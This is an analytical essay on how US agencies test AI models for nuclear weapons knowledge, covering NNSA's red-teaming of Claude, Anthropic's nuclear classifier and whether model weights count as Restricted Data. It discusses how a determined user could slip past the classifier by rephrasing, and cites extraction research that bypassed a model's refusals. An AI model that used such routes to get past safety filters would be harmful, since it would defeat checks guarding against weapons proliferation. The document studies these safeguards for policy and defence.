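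In November 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce, set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to bring the agencies together. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce's first members included the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and ten of the Department of Energy's laboratories. Members develop tests and carry out red-teaming together in fields that include radiological and nuclear security. The taskforce gave developers a single group to deal with, but officials from other agencies would still need clearance for access to Restricted Data to read NNSA's detailed findings.

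### What the Trump administration kept and replaced

President Trump took office in January 2025, before any of the department's deadlines. The testing capability was due in late February, the initial evaluations in April and the first report to the President in July. The memorandum did not require the department to publish any of this work.

The new administration kept much of the structure. In June 2025 the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, re-established the AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its AI Action Plan the following month, the administration gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, with help from agencies that had expertise in nuclear and other weapons. The TRAINS taskforce also continued, and NIST reported that more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026.

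CAISI has since signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements support testing in classified environments, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, a summary by the trade website Knowledge Hub Media. This removes one practical obstacle to testing models for nuclear weapons knowledge. But NIST said the tests would focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons may be absent from that list because officials still consider them the Department of Energy's responsibility, as they were under the 2024 memorandum.

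In June 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and said it burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates", but did not specifically criticize the testing of AI models for nuclear knowledge.

The published text of the new memorandum mostly concerns getting advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. It does not repeat the Department of Energy's task of testing models for nuclear risk, the 30-day limit or the yearly report to the President. The Secretary of Energy has a part in several other tasks, including developing partnerships with willing companies to secure their technology, which may involve joint red-teaming exercises. The Secretary of War, acting through the director of the NSA,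 and the Director of National Intelligence are to draw up standard testing methods for national security.

The task of nuclear testing may now be assigned in a classified document. The White House promised a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" within 90 days, which would have been early September 2026, and nuclear testing would be an obvious subject for it. The Department of Energy no longer has a public instruction to test models by set deadlines, but it can presumably still test any model a developer is willing to provide, because the new memorandum leaves intact the authority that Congress has given to each department.

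Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a "more cautious, custodial stance" in the memorandum and the executive order on AI security that Trump signed a few days earlier, after a period in which the administration had placed relatively few restrictions on AI companies. That may be true of frontier AI in general, but the public part of the memorandum is less demanding than its predecessor about testing models for nuclear weapons knowledge.

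The NSA's role has grown more visibly. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the agency was taking a key part in a new voluntary testing programme. The agency's deputy director did not name the companies taking part. The NSA specialises in electronic intelligence and computer security, so even complete access to models would not give it NNSA's ability to assess answers about weapon design.

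### NNSA's tests of Claude

The best-documented tests of AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge began in April 2024, six months before Biden's memorandum. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked NNSA to assess whether the models could contribute to nuclear proliferation. Anthropic has explained that it is hard for a private company to evaluate these risks alone because nuclear weapons information is sensitive. The company told the news site Axios, for its article *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, that NNSA started with Claude 3 Sonnet. This was the middle-sized model in a family of three, and Anthropic had a more capable model at the time.

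The testers first needed a secure place to use Claude, because classified questions typed into the public version, and the answers to them, would have passed through commercial servers run by people without clearances. Anthropic therefore used its partnership with Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing company, to prepare Claude for government use, and NNSA worked with the model in a Top Secret environment. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in such an environment before.

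This arrangement protected the conversations, but it could not change the status of other copies of the model. If the copy in the Top Secret cloud had the same weights as the public version, someone could also, in principle, get anything NNSA got from it from the copies on Anthropic's commercial servers, although there the model might refuse the request or a filter might block the answer.

It is also unclear how far the testers could use Restricted Data in their questions. "Top Secret" is a classification level, while Restricted Data is a separate category with its own access rules, and approval to handle one does not automatically cover the other. In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced a cloud for Secret Restricted Data. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* quotes an NNSA spokesperson calling it the first cloud to receive "enterprise authorization"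 for this type of data. The agency might have approved a single system for the earlier tests without giving it that wider authorisation. If it did not, the testers could have asked questions that revealed no Restricted Data and compared the answers with what they already knew.

NNSA staff then red-teamed Claude models in the secure environment for a year, according to Anthropic. NNSA's Wendin Smith told Axios that the purpose was to test AI's "ability to generate outputs that could potentially represent nuclear or radiological risks". Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has published the questions, the number of testers or the scoring method. It is also unknown whether NNSA tested fine-tuned copies, as Biden's memorandum later recommended.

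For each answer a model gives, the expert has to consider whether it is correct, whether the department protects the information, and whether it would help someone trying to build a weapon. These judgements need not agree. An answer may be accurate but already declassified, or it may touch on a protected subject but be wrong. A vague answer may also become informative after several follow-up questions. Classification officers are the natural people to judge whether the information is protected, and weapons designers to judge whether it would help build a weapon.

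The pilot ran until February 2025 and was also meant to cover Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June 2024. The public was already using both models when NNSA tested them. If the testers had found something alarming in 3.5 Sonnet that November, customers would already have had access to the model for about five months. Because the model was closed, Anthropic could still have filtered its answers or withdrawn it. A test after release would be much less useful for the company in the first section, which wants to publish its weights.

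The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) states that NNSA shared only high-level metrics and guidance with Anthropic, to protect sensitive nuclear information, and that Anthropic did not publish the results. According to Anthropic, one product of the tests was a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that it could share with Anthropic, which used it to build a nuclear classifier, a program that flags such conversations. Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025.

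Anthropic's staff learned what a worrying conversation looks like, but not what Claude knows. Anthropic, in turn, had to protect its users' data and could not simply give NNSA their conversations. The company considered it harder to reconcile a security agency's restrictions with those of a private business than to do the technical work.

Even a vague warning from NNSA could matter in court. Like the officials' warning to the editors of The Progressive, it might give a developer "reason to believe" that releasing a model would do harm. The developer could reply that it had no way of knowing which answers were dangerous or how to remove them.

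### The dispute of 2026

The pilot was partly meant to get Claude into government use. In August 2025, Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described the partnership with NNSA as a search for ways to deploy the model safely in top secret environments. Anthropic also joined the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which aims to combine the national laboratories' computers and data with advanced AI. Anthropic hoped to support scientific research through the programme. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that by early 2026 Claude was available across the Livermore weapons laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers.

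This made the testing vulnerable to an unrelated dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude to fire weapons without human involvement or to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon demanded access for every lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. His post gave agencies six months to phase it out, according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk".

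An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Department of Energy was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". That seems to include red-teaming, since testing Claude requires using it. But testing a model for danger differs from relying on it for government work, and officials who distrust a company have, if anything, more reason to examine its products. The spokesperson did not say whether the review covered red-teaming.

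The June memorandum offered a way to continue the testing. It directed agencies responsible for national security systems to end contracts with companies that had repeatedly acted against the White House's AI policies, but it allowed exceptions of up to a year and listed "test and evaluation arrangements" among the possible grounds. The memorandum does not name Anthropic, but one of the policies forbids suppliers from being able to block the government's use of an AI system, which is close to what the dispute was about. An agency head who granted an exception would have to report it in writing to two of the President's advisers, but would not have to tell the public.

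It is therefore not publicly known whether NNSA still tests Claude. The six months ended in late August 2026. The agency may have stopped, continued under an exception, or treated the tests as outside the order from the start. If it stopped completely, the government would know less about one leading developer's newest models, and Anthropic would have no outside experts able to tell it whether a new model knew too much about nuclear weapons.

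### Other developers

Public information about other companies mostly concerns the use of their models. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to provide its models to about 15,000 scientists connected with the national laboratories, including one model that would run on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that the work would include reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review how the laboratories used the models and advise on AI safety.

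Having cleared employees solves part of the problem described above. If their clearances covered Restricted Data and they needed the information for their work, NNSA could show them a marked transcript. Those employees still could not explain it to the colleagues who train the model. They might be able to suggest a change to the training without giving the reason, but their colleagues could not check whether the change had worked.

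A weapons scientist who uses a model every day at Los Alamos may well notice if its output includes something it should not. Such chance observations are useful but a poor substitute for a test, because the scientist is trying to get work done and has no reason to ask about every sensitive subject. The model may also repeat secret material that the scientist put into the conversation, which would not show whether the weights contain it. A good test would therefore have to keep the secret material out of the questions.

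NNSA's announcements suggest that it is at least as interested in adopting AI as in testing it. In December 2025 it asked industry for information on "transformational" AI capabilities for national security (NNSA 2025). Its administrator, Brandon Williams, told a conference in mid-2026 that the government "can no longer set the pace" in AI and had to keep up with industry, according to FedScoop. If companies release models faster than NNSA can test them, it will have to choose which ones to test, and a 30-day evaluation may be out of date soon after it ends.

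### Uplift and Restricted Data

Safety researchers usually measure a dangerous capability by the extra help it gives, which they call uplift. In the simplest design, one group of people attempts a task with the model and a similar group attempts it with only the internet. If a proportion p₁ of the first group succeeds and p₀ of the second, then

uplift = p₁ − p₀.

Suppose 10 of 40 people succeed with the model and 4 of 40 succeed without it. The uplift is 25% − 10%, or 15 percentage points. Groups this small could easily differ by several points by chance, so a serious study would need more people or a larger effect.

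This design is hard to use for nuclear weapons. Participants who did well might produce Restricted Data, which uncleared people could not keep. Giving everyone a clearance first would mean recruiting from a narrow group, and the results might not hold for the untrained people or foreign engineers the government worries about. Researchers could set tasks from civil nuclear engineering instead, but they would have to guess how well success on those tasks predicts success on weapons work. The Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s avoided the secrecy problem by having the government employ the physicists, but it had only a few participants and no comparison group.

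The published accounts of NNSA's work with Anthropic give no figure for uplift, meaning how much Claude would help someone trying to build a nuclear weapon. The percentages that Anthropic released measure how accurately its nuclear classifier sorted test conversations, not how much Claude knows.

An uplift figure would not settle the legal question. A model might produce Restricted Data that gives almost no uplift, such as a single protected number that is useless without the rest of the design, or it might give a lot of uplift without producing any Restricted Data, by teaching declassified physics and correcting the user's calculations. Whether the Act applies depends on what the model's answers contain, while uplift depends on what someone, such as a terrorist group, could do with them. The two overlap somewhat under the department's rules, because the director of classification must consider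 how much an adversary would gain from new information.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, doubts that there is much for the tests to find. The institute summarises her view of Anthropic's nuclear safeguards as "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, a classifier to guard them is pointless. By the same argument, NNSA's tests would seem unnecessary for any model trained on public text.

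Her premise is correct, because a model cannot recall a document it was not trained on, but it can still draw inferences from published sources, as the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment did. In 2024 the White House warned that AI systems had extracted "previously inaccessible insight" from redacted and anonymised data, and told the Department of Energy and other agencies to consider this when declassifying documents. Testing is needed to show whether any current model can do the same with nuclear weapons, and the results of those tests are secret.

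### What the silence means

No published result shows that a model has produced Restricted Data, but outsiders can infer little from this. When Axios reported on the pilot in November 2024, Anthropic declined to disclose the findings because the testing was so sensitive, and it would presumably have declined whatever NNSA had found.

The point can be put in terms of probability. Let R be the claim that some tested model has produced Restricted Data. On hearing nothing, a reader should adjust the odds of R by the ratio

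P(silence | R) / P(silence | not R).

If officials and companies would keep quiet in either case, both probabilities of silence are close to 1, and so is their ratio. Silence then gives the reader little reason to change their earlier view. But a leak is somewhat more likely if there is something to leak, so the ratio is probably a little below 1, and years of silence about many models would be mildly reassuring.

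Officials also have a reason not to announce that a model has passed. If NNSA published a statement after every pass, its silence about another model would suggest a failure, and foreign governments would know which model to question.

Claude stayed on sale after NNSA began its tests, which is slightly better evidence because it shows that the government did not force Anthropic to withdraw it. The testers may have found no Restricted Data, or they may have found some and considered Anthropic's safeguards adequate. The department's lawyers may also have doubted that the Act applied to a commercial model. An outsider cannot tell which explanation is correct, and a developer that has received only high-level feedback may not be able to either.

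## Filtering a model's answers instead of restricting its weights

A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers can monitor or block the model's answers. Anthropic took this approach with the nuclear classifier it announced with NNSA on 21 August 2025. If such a filter worked well enough, the company's lawyers could argue that no secret reaches the public, so the government has no reason to treat the weights as Restricted Data. That argument depends on how well the filter works and on whether the weights might end up somewhere the filter doesn't apply.

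### How the nuclear classifier works

The classifier labels conversations with Claude much as a spam filter labels emails. It has to distinguish a student asking about reactors from someone trying to build a bomb, although both may use the same vocabulary.

Anthropic built the classifier from a list of warning signs that NNSA drew up after its red-teaming. NNSA could share the list with uncleared staff because a warning sign can describe the kind of help a user wants without supplying the answer. But merely mentioning some topics would reveal something about weapon design, so NNSA would have had to leave those out or describe them vaguely. The classifier may therefore be weakest on the subjects the government most wants to protect.

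Anthropic then needed conversations to test the classifier on, but neither side could send the other real ones. NNSA instead supplied example prompts, which Anthropic used to generate more than 300 synthetic ones, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Some were meant to be harmful and others harmless. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the scores against the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

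In the published test, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of prompts correctly, which the announcement rounded to 96%. These figures do not measure how often the classifier would catch Restricted Data, because a worrying conversation may contain none, and the answer to a seemingly ordinary physics question may contain some.

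Anthropic was already running the classifier on a percentage of real Claude conversations. It caught some deliberately harmful prompts written by Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. It also wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons when events in the Middle East put the weapons in the news. A second system, which summarises and reviews several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. Catching the red-teamers' prompts is encouraging but limited evidence that the classifier works, since Anthropic did not report how many it missed, and a real weapons programme would try harder to disguise its questions.

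### What the test figures can establish

Because the classifier raised no false alarms, all its errors were harmful prompts that it missed. This makes it possible to work out roughly how many prompts of each kind the test contained. If h is the share of harmful prompts, then

5.2% × h = 3.8%, so h ≈ 73%.

About 219 of the 300 prompts were harmful, and the classifier missed about 11 of them. The finding of no false alarms is based on only about 81 harmless prompts.

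A small sample can easily miss a rare error. If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n harmless prompts is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n.

Three false alarms on 81 harmless prompts is a rate of about 3.7%. Dividing by all 300 prompts would give 1%, which understates the rate because a harmful prompt cannot produce a false alarm.

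Even the 3.7% figure is valid only if the prompts were independent of one another and typical of real use. Anthropic generated them from NNSA's examples, so many probably resembled each other, and repeated refinement may have fitted the classifier to them. Axios reported that the company used synthetic prompts for training as well as testing. Anthropic did not say whether the final figures came from prompts it had kept aside. It said the result suggested that the classifier "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions", but a test on 80 synthetic prompts cannot show that.

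The false-alarm rate matters because real misuse is presumably very rare. Suppose that 10 conversations in a million are real attempts to get help with a nuclear weapon. This number is hypothetical, as nobody has published a real one. If the classifier read all million conversations and caught 94.8% of the real attempts, it would catch between 9 and 10 of them. The number of innocent conversations it flagged would depend on the false-alarm rate:

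| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% (the most the test leaves plausible) | about 37,000 | 1 in 3,900 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 1 in 12 |

To establish the lowest of these rates, Anthropic would need about 30,000 harmless conversations without a single false alarm.

The first row is probably too pessimistic. Most conversations with Claude have nothing to do with nuclear physics, and a classifier is unlikely to flag a request for a recipe. Suppose instead, again hypothetically, that 1,000 of the million conversations concern nuclear subjects and that the classifier flags none of the others. A false-alarm rate of 3.7% would then produce about 37 false alarms, and about one flag in five would be real, which human reviewers could easily handle.

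Adding a second check also reduces false alarms. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a similar arrangement for blocking harmful answers. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. The first can raise more false alarms because it does not refuse anything itself. If the second stage cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real attempts, the 37,000 false alarms in the first row would fall to 370, and about 9 of the 10 real attempts would remain. The second stage would do worse if both classifiers misclassified the same conversations.

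For the legal argument, missed conversations matter more than false alarms. A miss rate of 5.2% is low for a single attempt, but a determined user can rephrase the question. If each attempt independently had a 5.2% chance of being missed, the user would have an even chance of getting at least one past the classifier in 13 attempts. Anthropic could suspend the account after the first flag, though the user might open another. The classifier also cannot catch anything in conversations it does not scan. If it scanned one conversation in ten, it would catch fewer than one in ten attempts. Anthropic has not published what proportion it scans.

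### Doubts about guarding knowledge

Heidy Khlaaf objects to NNSA's tests on the grounds that a model never trained on nuclear secrets can't reveal any. The same objection applies to the classifier. But the classifier could still help identify people who persistently ask for help with a weapon, even if every answer they get is wrong. And if Khlaaf is right, a developer that trains only on public text faces little legal risk under the Atomic Energy Act.

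In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop frontier models, held workshops with a Vienna research centre on the security of civilian nuclear sites. Its *Research Update* (2026) reports that the nuclear security specialists who took part thought the main obstacle for a malicious actor was getting high-quality nuclear material. They considered knowledge a lesser obstacle, and had difficulty identifying nuclear knowledge that would be harmful on its own, apart from the security of the sites. Protecting the sites and the material might therefore be a better use of effort than restricting what models can do.

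This is a good reason not to expect too much from a classifier, but it is weaker when the concern is a government that already has nuclear material or can make it, as in the Progressive case. The workshops also deliberately left out weapons development, because it was hard to make progress on it without classified information. Under the Act, a fact can be Restricted Data even if nobody could use it without plutonium, because the definition does not depend on whether knowledge is the main obstacle.

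### Whether other developers followed

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, which it founded with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The company hoped the partnership would become a "blueprint" for any developer, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

There is no public evidence that any other company has adopted the classifier. The Frontier Model Forum's research update lists classifiers among several possible safeguards but does not report that a member uses one for nuclear weapons. According to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page, the Forum publishes such material only after expert review because the material could be hazardous. A company might therefore have adopted the classifier without announcing it. It would still have needed NNSA's help, or at least NNSA's list, to do what Anthropic did.

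Anthropic's 2026 reports concentrate on other weapons. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, stated that the company relied on partners for its assessments of nuclear and radiological weapons. The summary of the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, lists tests for chemical and biological weapons and does not mention nuclear ones. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and two kinds of AI development. The *System Card* (2026) for that model describes these classifiers as additions to the company's standard safeguards, which may still include the nuclear classifier.

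The dispute with the Pentagon makes the classifier's future less certain. Anthropic could keep running it without NNSA, but the company could not use the agency's knowledge to update the list of indicators or have government experts check the labels.

### Whether a filter changes the legal status of the weights

Zhang and Henderson suggest that, with effective filtering, only a model's outputs might be born secret. This would suit developers with closed access well. They could keep training and selling their models, and the government would be concerned only with the occasional answer that got past the filter.

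Filtering a model's answers fits the Act's rules on communication better than its definition of Restricted Data. If the filter stopped every secret, the developer would communicate none to the public, and the government would have little to object to. But section 11(y) defines Restricted Data by its subject, not by who can access it. Filtering is like locking a secret report in a safe, where the report is still secret. If weights contain a weapon secret in the legal sense, which is a separate question, filtering the answers does not remove it.

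Timing is another problem, because a developer trains the weights before attaching the filter. If the weights were Restricted Data from birth, they would already have that status when the developer switched the filter on, and under section 142 only the government can remove data from the category. Zhang and Henderson's view would therefore require the weights' status to depend on how the developer later deployed the model, which is hard to reconcile with classification at birth.

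In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights. The public gets Fable 5, with filters that restrict its help in biology and cybersecurity, while a small number of vetted partners get Mythos 5, with the relevant filters lifted. If a company did the same with a nuclear filter, and the filter determined legal status, identical files would be secret in one product and not in the other. A filter on public conversations also would not keep secrets from the company's own testers. Anthropic gives staff and outside experts a version without safeguards so that they can measure what a model can do.

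A court more sympathetic to developers could avoid these problems by asking only whether the company was likely to disclose anything. It would then have to decide how reliable a filter must be, and the Act sets no acceptable error rate. Zhang and Henderson themselves call safeguards added after training "fairly porous". But by June 2026, Anthropic considered its cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break, so a strong filter may be achievable. The August 2025 nuclear classifier would be poor evidence that disclosure was unlikely, because Anthropic described it as flagging conversations on part of its traffic, whereas its chemical and biological weapons filters block answers.

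Even a perfect filter protects only the copy of the model it is attached to. Anthropic believes that a determined and well-resourced state could have a "significant chance" of reaching the unfiltered biological capabilities of Mythos 5, for instance by stealing the weights. The company does not think such states are prioritizing this, or that its model is at greater risk than others on the market. But the Act was mainly meant to keep secrets from such states, and their success would depend on the company's computer security rather than its filter. Theft alone would not make the developer guilty of communicating anything, since the thief would be committing the crime. But the risk of theft weakens the argument that the weights don't need legal protection if the answers are filtered.

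A company that releases its weights openly could publish a classifier with them, but users could run the model without it. Zhang and Henderson therefore exclude most open-weight models from their suggestion. The company could instead try to keep dangerous material out of the training data, a safeguard that would be part of every copy of the model. The Frontier Model Forum considers this approach promising but unproven. Filtering the data also would not stop a capable model from working out a secret from the physics that remained.

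## Deciding whether weights contain the information they can reproduce

A developer needs to know whether its file of weights is Restricted Data, even if it filters the model's answers. Drawings, reports and calculations are easy to judge under section 11(y) because a trained person can read them. Only a computer can turn weights into something a person can read, so it is harder to decide whether the definition covers them.

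### What "data concerning" could mean for a file of numbers

Weights are data in the ordinary computing sense, so the harder question is whether they are data "concerning" weapon design, as the definition requires. If a company trained a model only on simulated nuclear explosions, an official could reasonably say that the whole file concerned weapon design, much as a table of test measurements does. A general-purpose model's weights concern weapon design only in the same sense that they concern cooking and French grammar. If that were enough, the Act would cover almost every language model, including those that can reproduce only the physics in a school textbook.

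An official could take a narrower approach by applying the department's test for classified matter, which is whether it "contains or reveals" classified information. The official would then ask whether the file contains or reveals a particular secret, and could ignore everything else in it.

The verbs "contain" and "reveal" can lead to different answers. An encrypted report contains a secret but reveals nothing to a person without the key, which is why governments send encrypted secrets over public networks. With model weights, anyone who can type a question may be able to get the secret out, even though no engineer can point to it in the file. Since the Act is meant to stop secrets from spreading, an official would probably rely on "reveals", while a developer would argue that weights cannot reveal a secret they do not contain.

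Zhang and Henderson's argument requires nuclear information to be both embedded in the weights and publicly retrievable. Training can encode a fact about weapon design in the weights, and anyone who downloads them can then prompt the model for it. On this view, publishing the weights communicates the fact.

They also suggest that the weights would become secret when the model encoded the information. That would happen at some unmarked point in a training run lasting weeks or months. The company would already have made backup copies and given its engineers access before anyone thought to ask the model about weapons.

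### What extraction experiments have found

Computer scientists have studied a similar question about ordinary text, mainly because of copyright disputes. They say a model has memorised a particular piece of training data if training has encoded it in the weights. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce that data. Successful extraction is good evidence of memorisation, but a failed attempt may only mean that the tester used the wrong prompt.

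*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper et al., 2026) describes the standard test. A researcher takes a passage of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from the training data, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. A match of that length rules out luck, because even a model with a 50% chance of guessing each token would get all 50 right only about once in a quadrillion attempts.

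*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that memorisation varied widely between books and between models. Two of Meta's models, each with 70 billion weights, appeared to have memorised most of several books and all of a few. Smaller models had generally memorised less.

Ahmed and colleagues then tried four closed commercial models, whose developers had added safeguards against this. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word when simply asked to continue the text. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% of the book after the researchers bypassed its refusals, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped after 4.0%. Each figure comes from one run, and the settings differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. The researchers tried eleven books still in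 copyright and recovered 10% or less in most of their experiments.

Weights can therefore hold long, exact texts that nobody could find by opening the file. But a famous novel is easy to memorise, because copies and quotations of it appear all over the web, and researchers suspect that repetition is a main cause of memorisation. A model is less likely to memorise a weapon fact that appeared once in an obscure report.

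A weapon secret may also be very short, perhaps a single number. That makes it easier to store than a novel, but makes a correct answer much weaker evidence that the model has stored the secret.

### How often the right answer must appear

A language model chooses each piece of text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If the right answer appears with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent attempts is

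1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the right answer appears once in 1,000 attempts on average. A tester who asks ten times has about a 1% chance of seeing it and will probably pass the model. The chance rises to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, in 1,000 attempts and to about 95% in 3,000. Without an agreed threshold, the legal status of the file would depend on how many times the tester asked. Somebody who has downloaded the weights can ask as often as their computers allow.

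But a single correct answer shouldn't be enough to show that a model's weights contain a secret. If the secret were a two-digit number, a person rolling two ten-sided dice would get it about once in 100 rolls, and almost certainly at least once in 1,000. The dice contain no nuclear data, and the person could not tell which roll was right. A model that gave the correct number once in 1,000 attempts would do worse than chance.

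A sensible test would compare the model with blind guessing and measure whether the right answer stands out from the wrong ones. If the correct number made up 30% of the answers and no other number made up more than 5%, a user who knew nothing about weapons could find it by asking a few dozen times and taking the most common answer. A foreign weapons laboratory could use a model that was right much less often, because the laboratory could check the candidate answers by calculation or experiment. Government testers already know the answer, so they will recognise a rare correct response that most users would discard along with the wrong ones.

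The tester also has to decide how closely an output must match the original to count. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measured a probability of zero that a model would produce one passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly as printed, but a probability of 86% when versions within five small edits were also counted. An exact-match test would have missed text that the model reproduces almost perfectly most of the time. Only an expert could say whether a weapon parameter that is wrong by a tenth is useless or could save an engineer months of work.

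Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds for when a model raises questions of nuclear secrecy. A usable threshold would have to include the number of attempts, the permitted error and the user's assumed knowledge, none of which the Act provides.

### What is in the file before anyone asks

The easiest case for the government is a model that a weapons laboratory has trained on its own secret reports. Even before anyone queries the model, its weights hold the changes made by those reports, mixed with changes from all the other training text, and may hold memorised passages. Officials would almost certainly classify all the weights without testing them, because they know the model was trained on secret material and cannot show that nobody could recover it. They treat a disk that has held secret files with the same caution.

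Caution about a model does not prove that its weights contain a secret. The experiments with books suggest that a model may be unable to reproduce most of its training text. If a private company unknowingly trained a model on a leaked report, the government might be able to prove that the report was in the training data but not that the weights contained any secret from it.

A company might instead train a model on the public web, including a post that reveals a nuclear weapon secret the government never declassified. If the model memorises the post, its weights contain the secret in the same way that they would contain a memorised novel. Unofficial publication does not stop a fact from being Restricted Data, so Zhang and Henderson's argument applies in full.

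If the weights are Restricted Data, then so are the web page, any archived copy of it and a search engine's index, which would all contain the same secret in plain text. Acting against the model alone would do little to stop a reader who could find the page, and it would confirm that the page was right. The government could reply that most people would not know which page to look for or whether to trust it, and that a model might solve both problems for them.

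It is harder to say what the file contains when the model has combined public facts into something secret. Training can sometimes combine them. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) gave a model further training on only the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris without seeing the distances again or writing out its reasoning. No training document had given the answer, but it could be obtained from the weights. The effect was unreliable, especially in smaller models and on complicated problems. If it happened with weapon physics, the file would hold a secret that no public document contained.

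Perhaps more often, a model works out an answer after the user asks, by writing a long chain of reasoning. Its weights then contain the public facts and the ability to combine them, but not the result, which the model produces only when someone runs it. The government argued in 1979 that assembling public facts can create a secret, but Morland's article already stated the result he had reached.

A tester could try to distinguish a stored conclusion from a derived one by asking the model to answer immediately, then asking again and letting it reason first. A correct immediate answer suggests that the conclusion is stored, while one that appears only after thousands of words of reasoning suggests that the model derived it. The test is imperfect because a model may also need some reasoning to recall a stored fact.

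The hardest case for the government is an agent, meaning a model that can operate other programs. An agent might search for papers, write a simulation, run it on another computer, study the output and keep trying for several days. It might then have a number that nobody has published. Before it started, its weights held knowledge of physics, programming and how to search, but the number did not exist anywhere in the system.

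The number may well be Restricted Data once it appears, but it is much less plausible that the weights contained it beforehand. If the tester disconnects the tools and the model can no longer produce the number, the weights were only one of several things needed to produce it. An official who claimed that the weights "reveal" the secret would have to explain why the simulation program and the search engine do not reveal it too. Zhang and Henderson leave this question open and recommend that the government test for such agents as well as for embedded information.

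### Whether only some of the weights could be secret

Zhang and Henderson suggest that perhaps only the weights attributable to the nuclear information would be born secret. If so, a developer could remove a small part of the file and publish the rest.

Somebody would first have to find those weights. Officials can black out a paragraph in a report because they can see where it begins and ends, but a fact in a model usually has no such boundaries. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post by a critic of a German copyright ruling, points out that memorised text results from patterns spread across the model, not from a single weight, and that these patterns interact with the model's general ability to use language.

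Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested a well-known method for finding the layer of a model that stores a fact. If the method worked as people assumed, the layer it identified should have been the best place to change the fact. The researchers found almost no connection between the layer the method identified and the best layer to edit, and they could often change a fact by editing a different layer. If an official asked a company to remove the weights responsible for a fact, its engineers might therefore disagree about which weights those were.

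Even if engineers agreed on which weights held the secret, those weights would reveal nothing once removed, because they cannot produce an answer without the rest of the model. The remaining weights might still reveal the secret if the model had encoded it in more than one way. It makes more sense to ask whether the whole file reveals the secret, and then whether an altered version still does.

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tested whether that knowledge was gone. Deeb and Roger retrained models that had been through unlearning on some of the lost facts, then asked about other lost facts that could not be inferred from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. Since the retraining had not supplied those answers, most of the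 information must still have been in the weights.

A model that gives no correct answer in 1,000 attempts may therefore still contain the secret. Testing an open-weight model only by asking it questions will miss whatever users could recover by retraining it.

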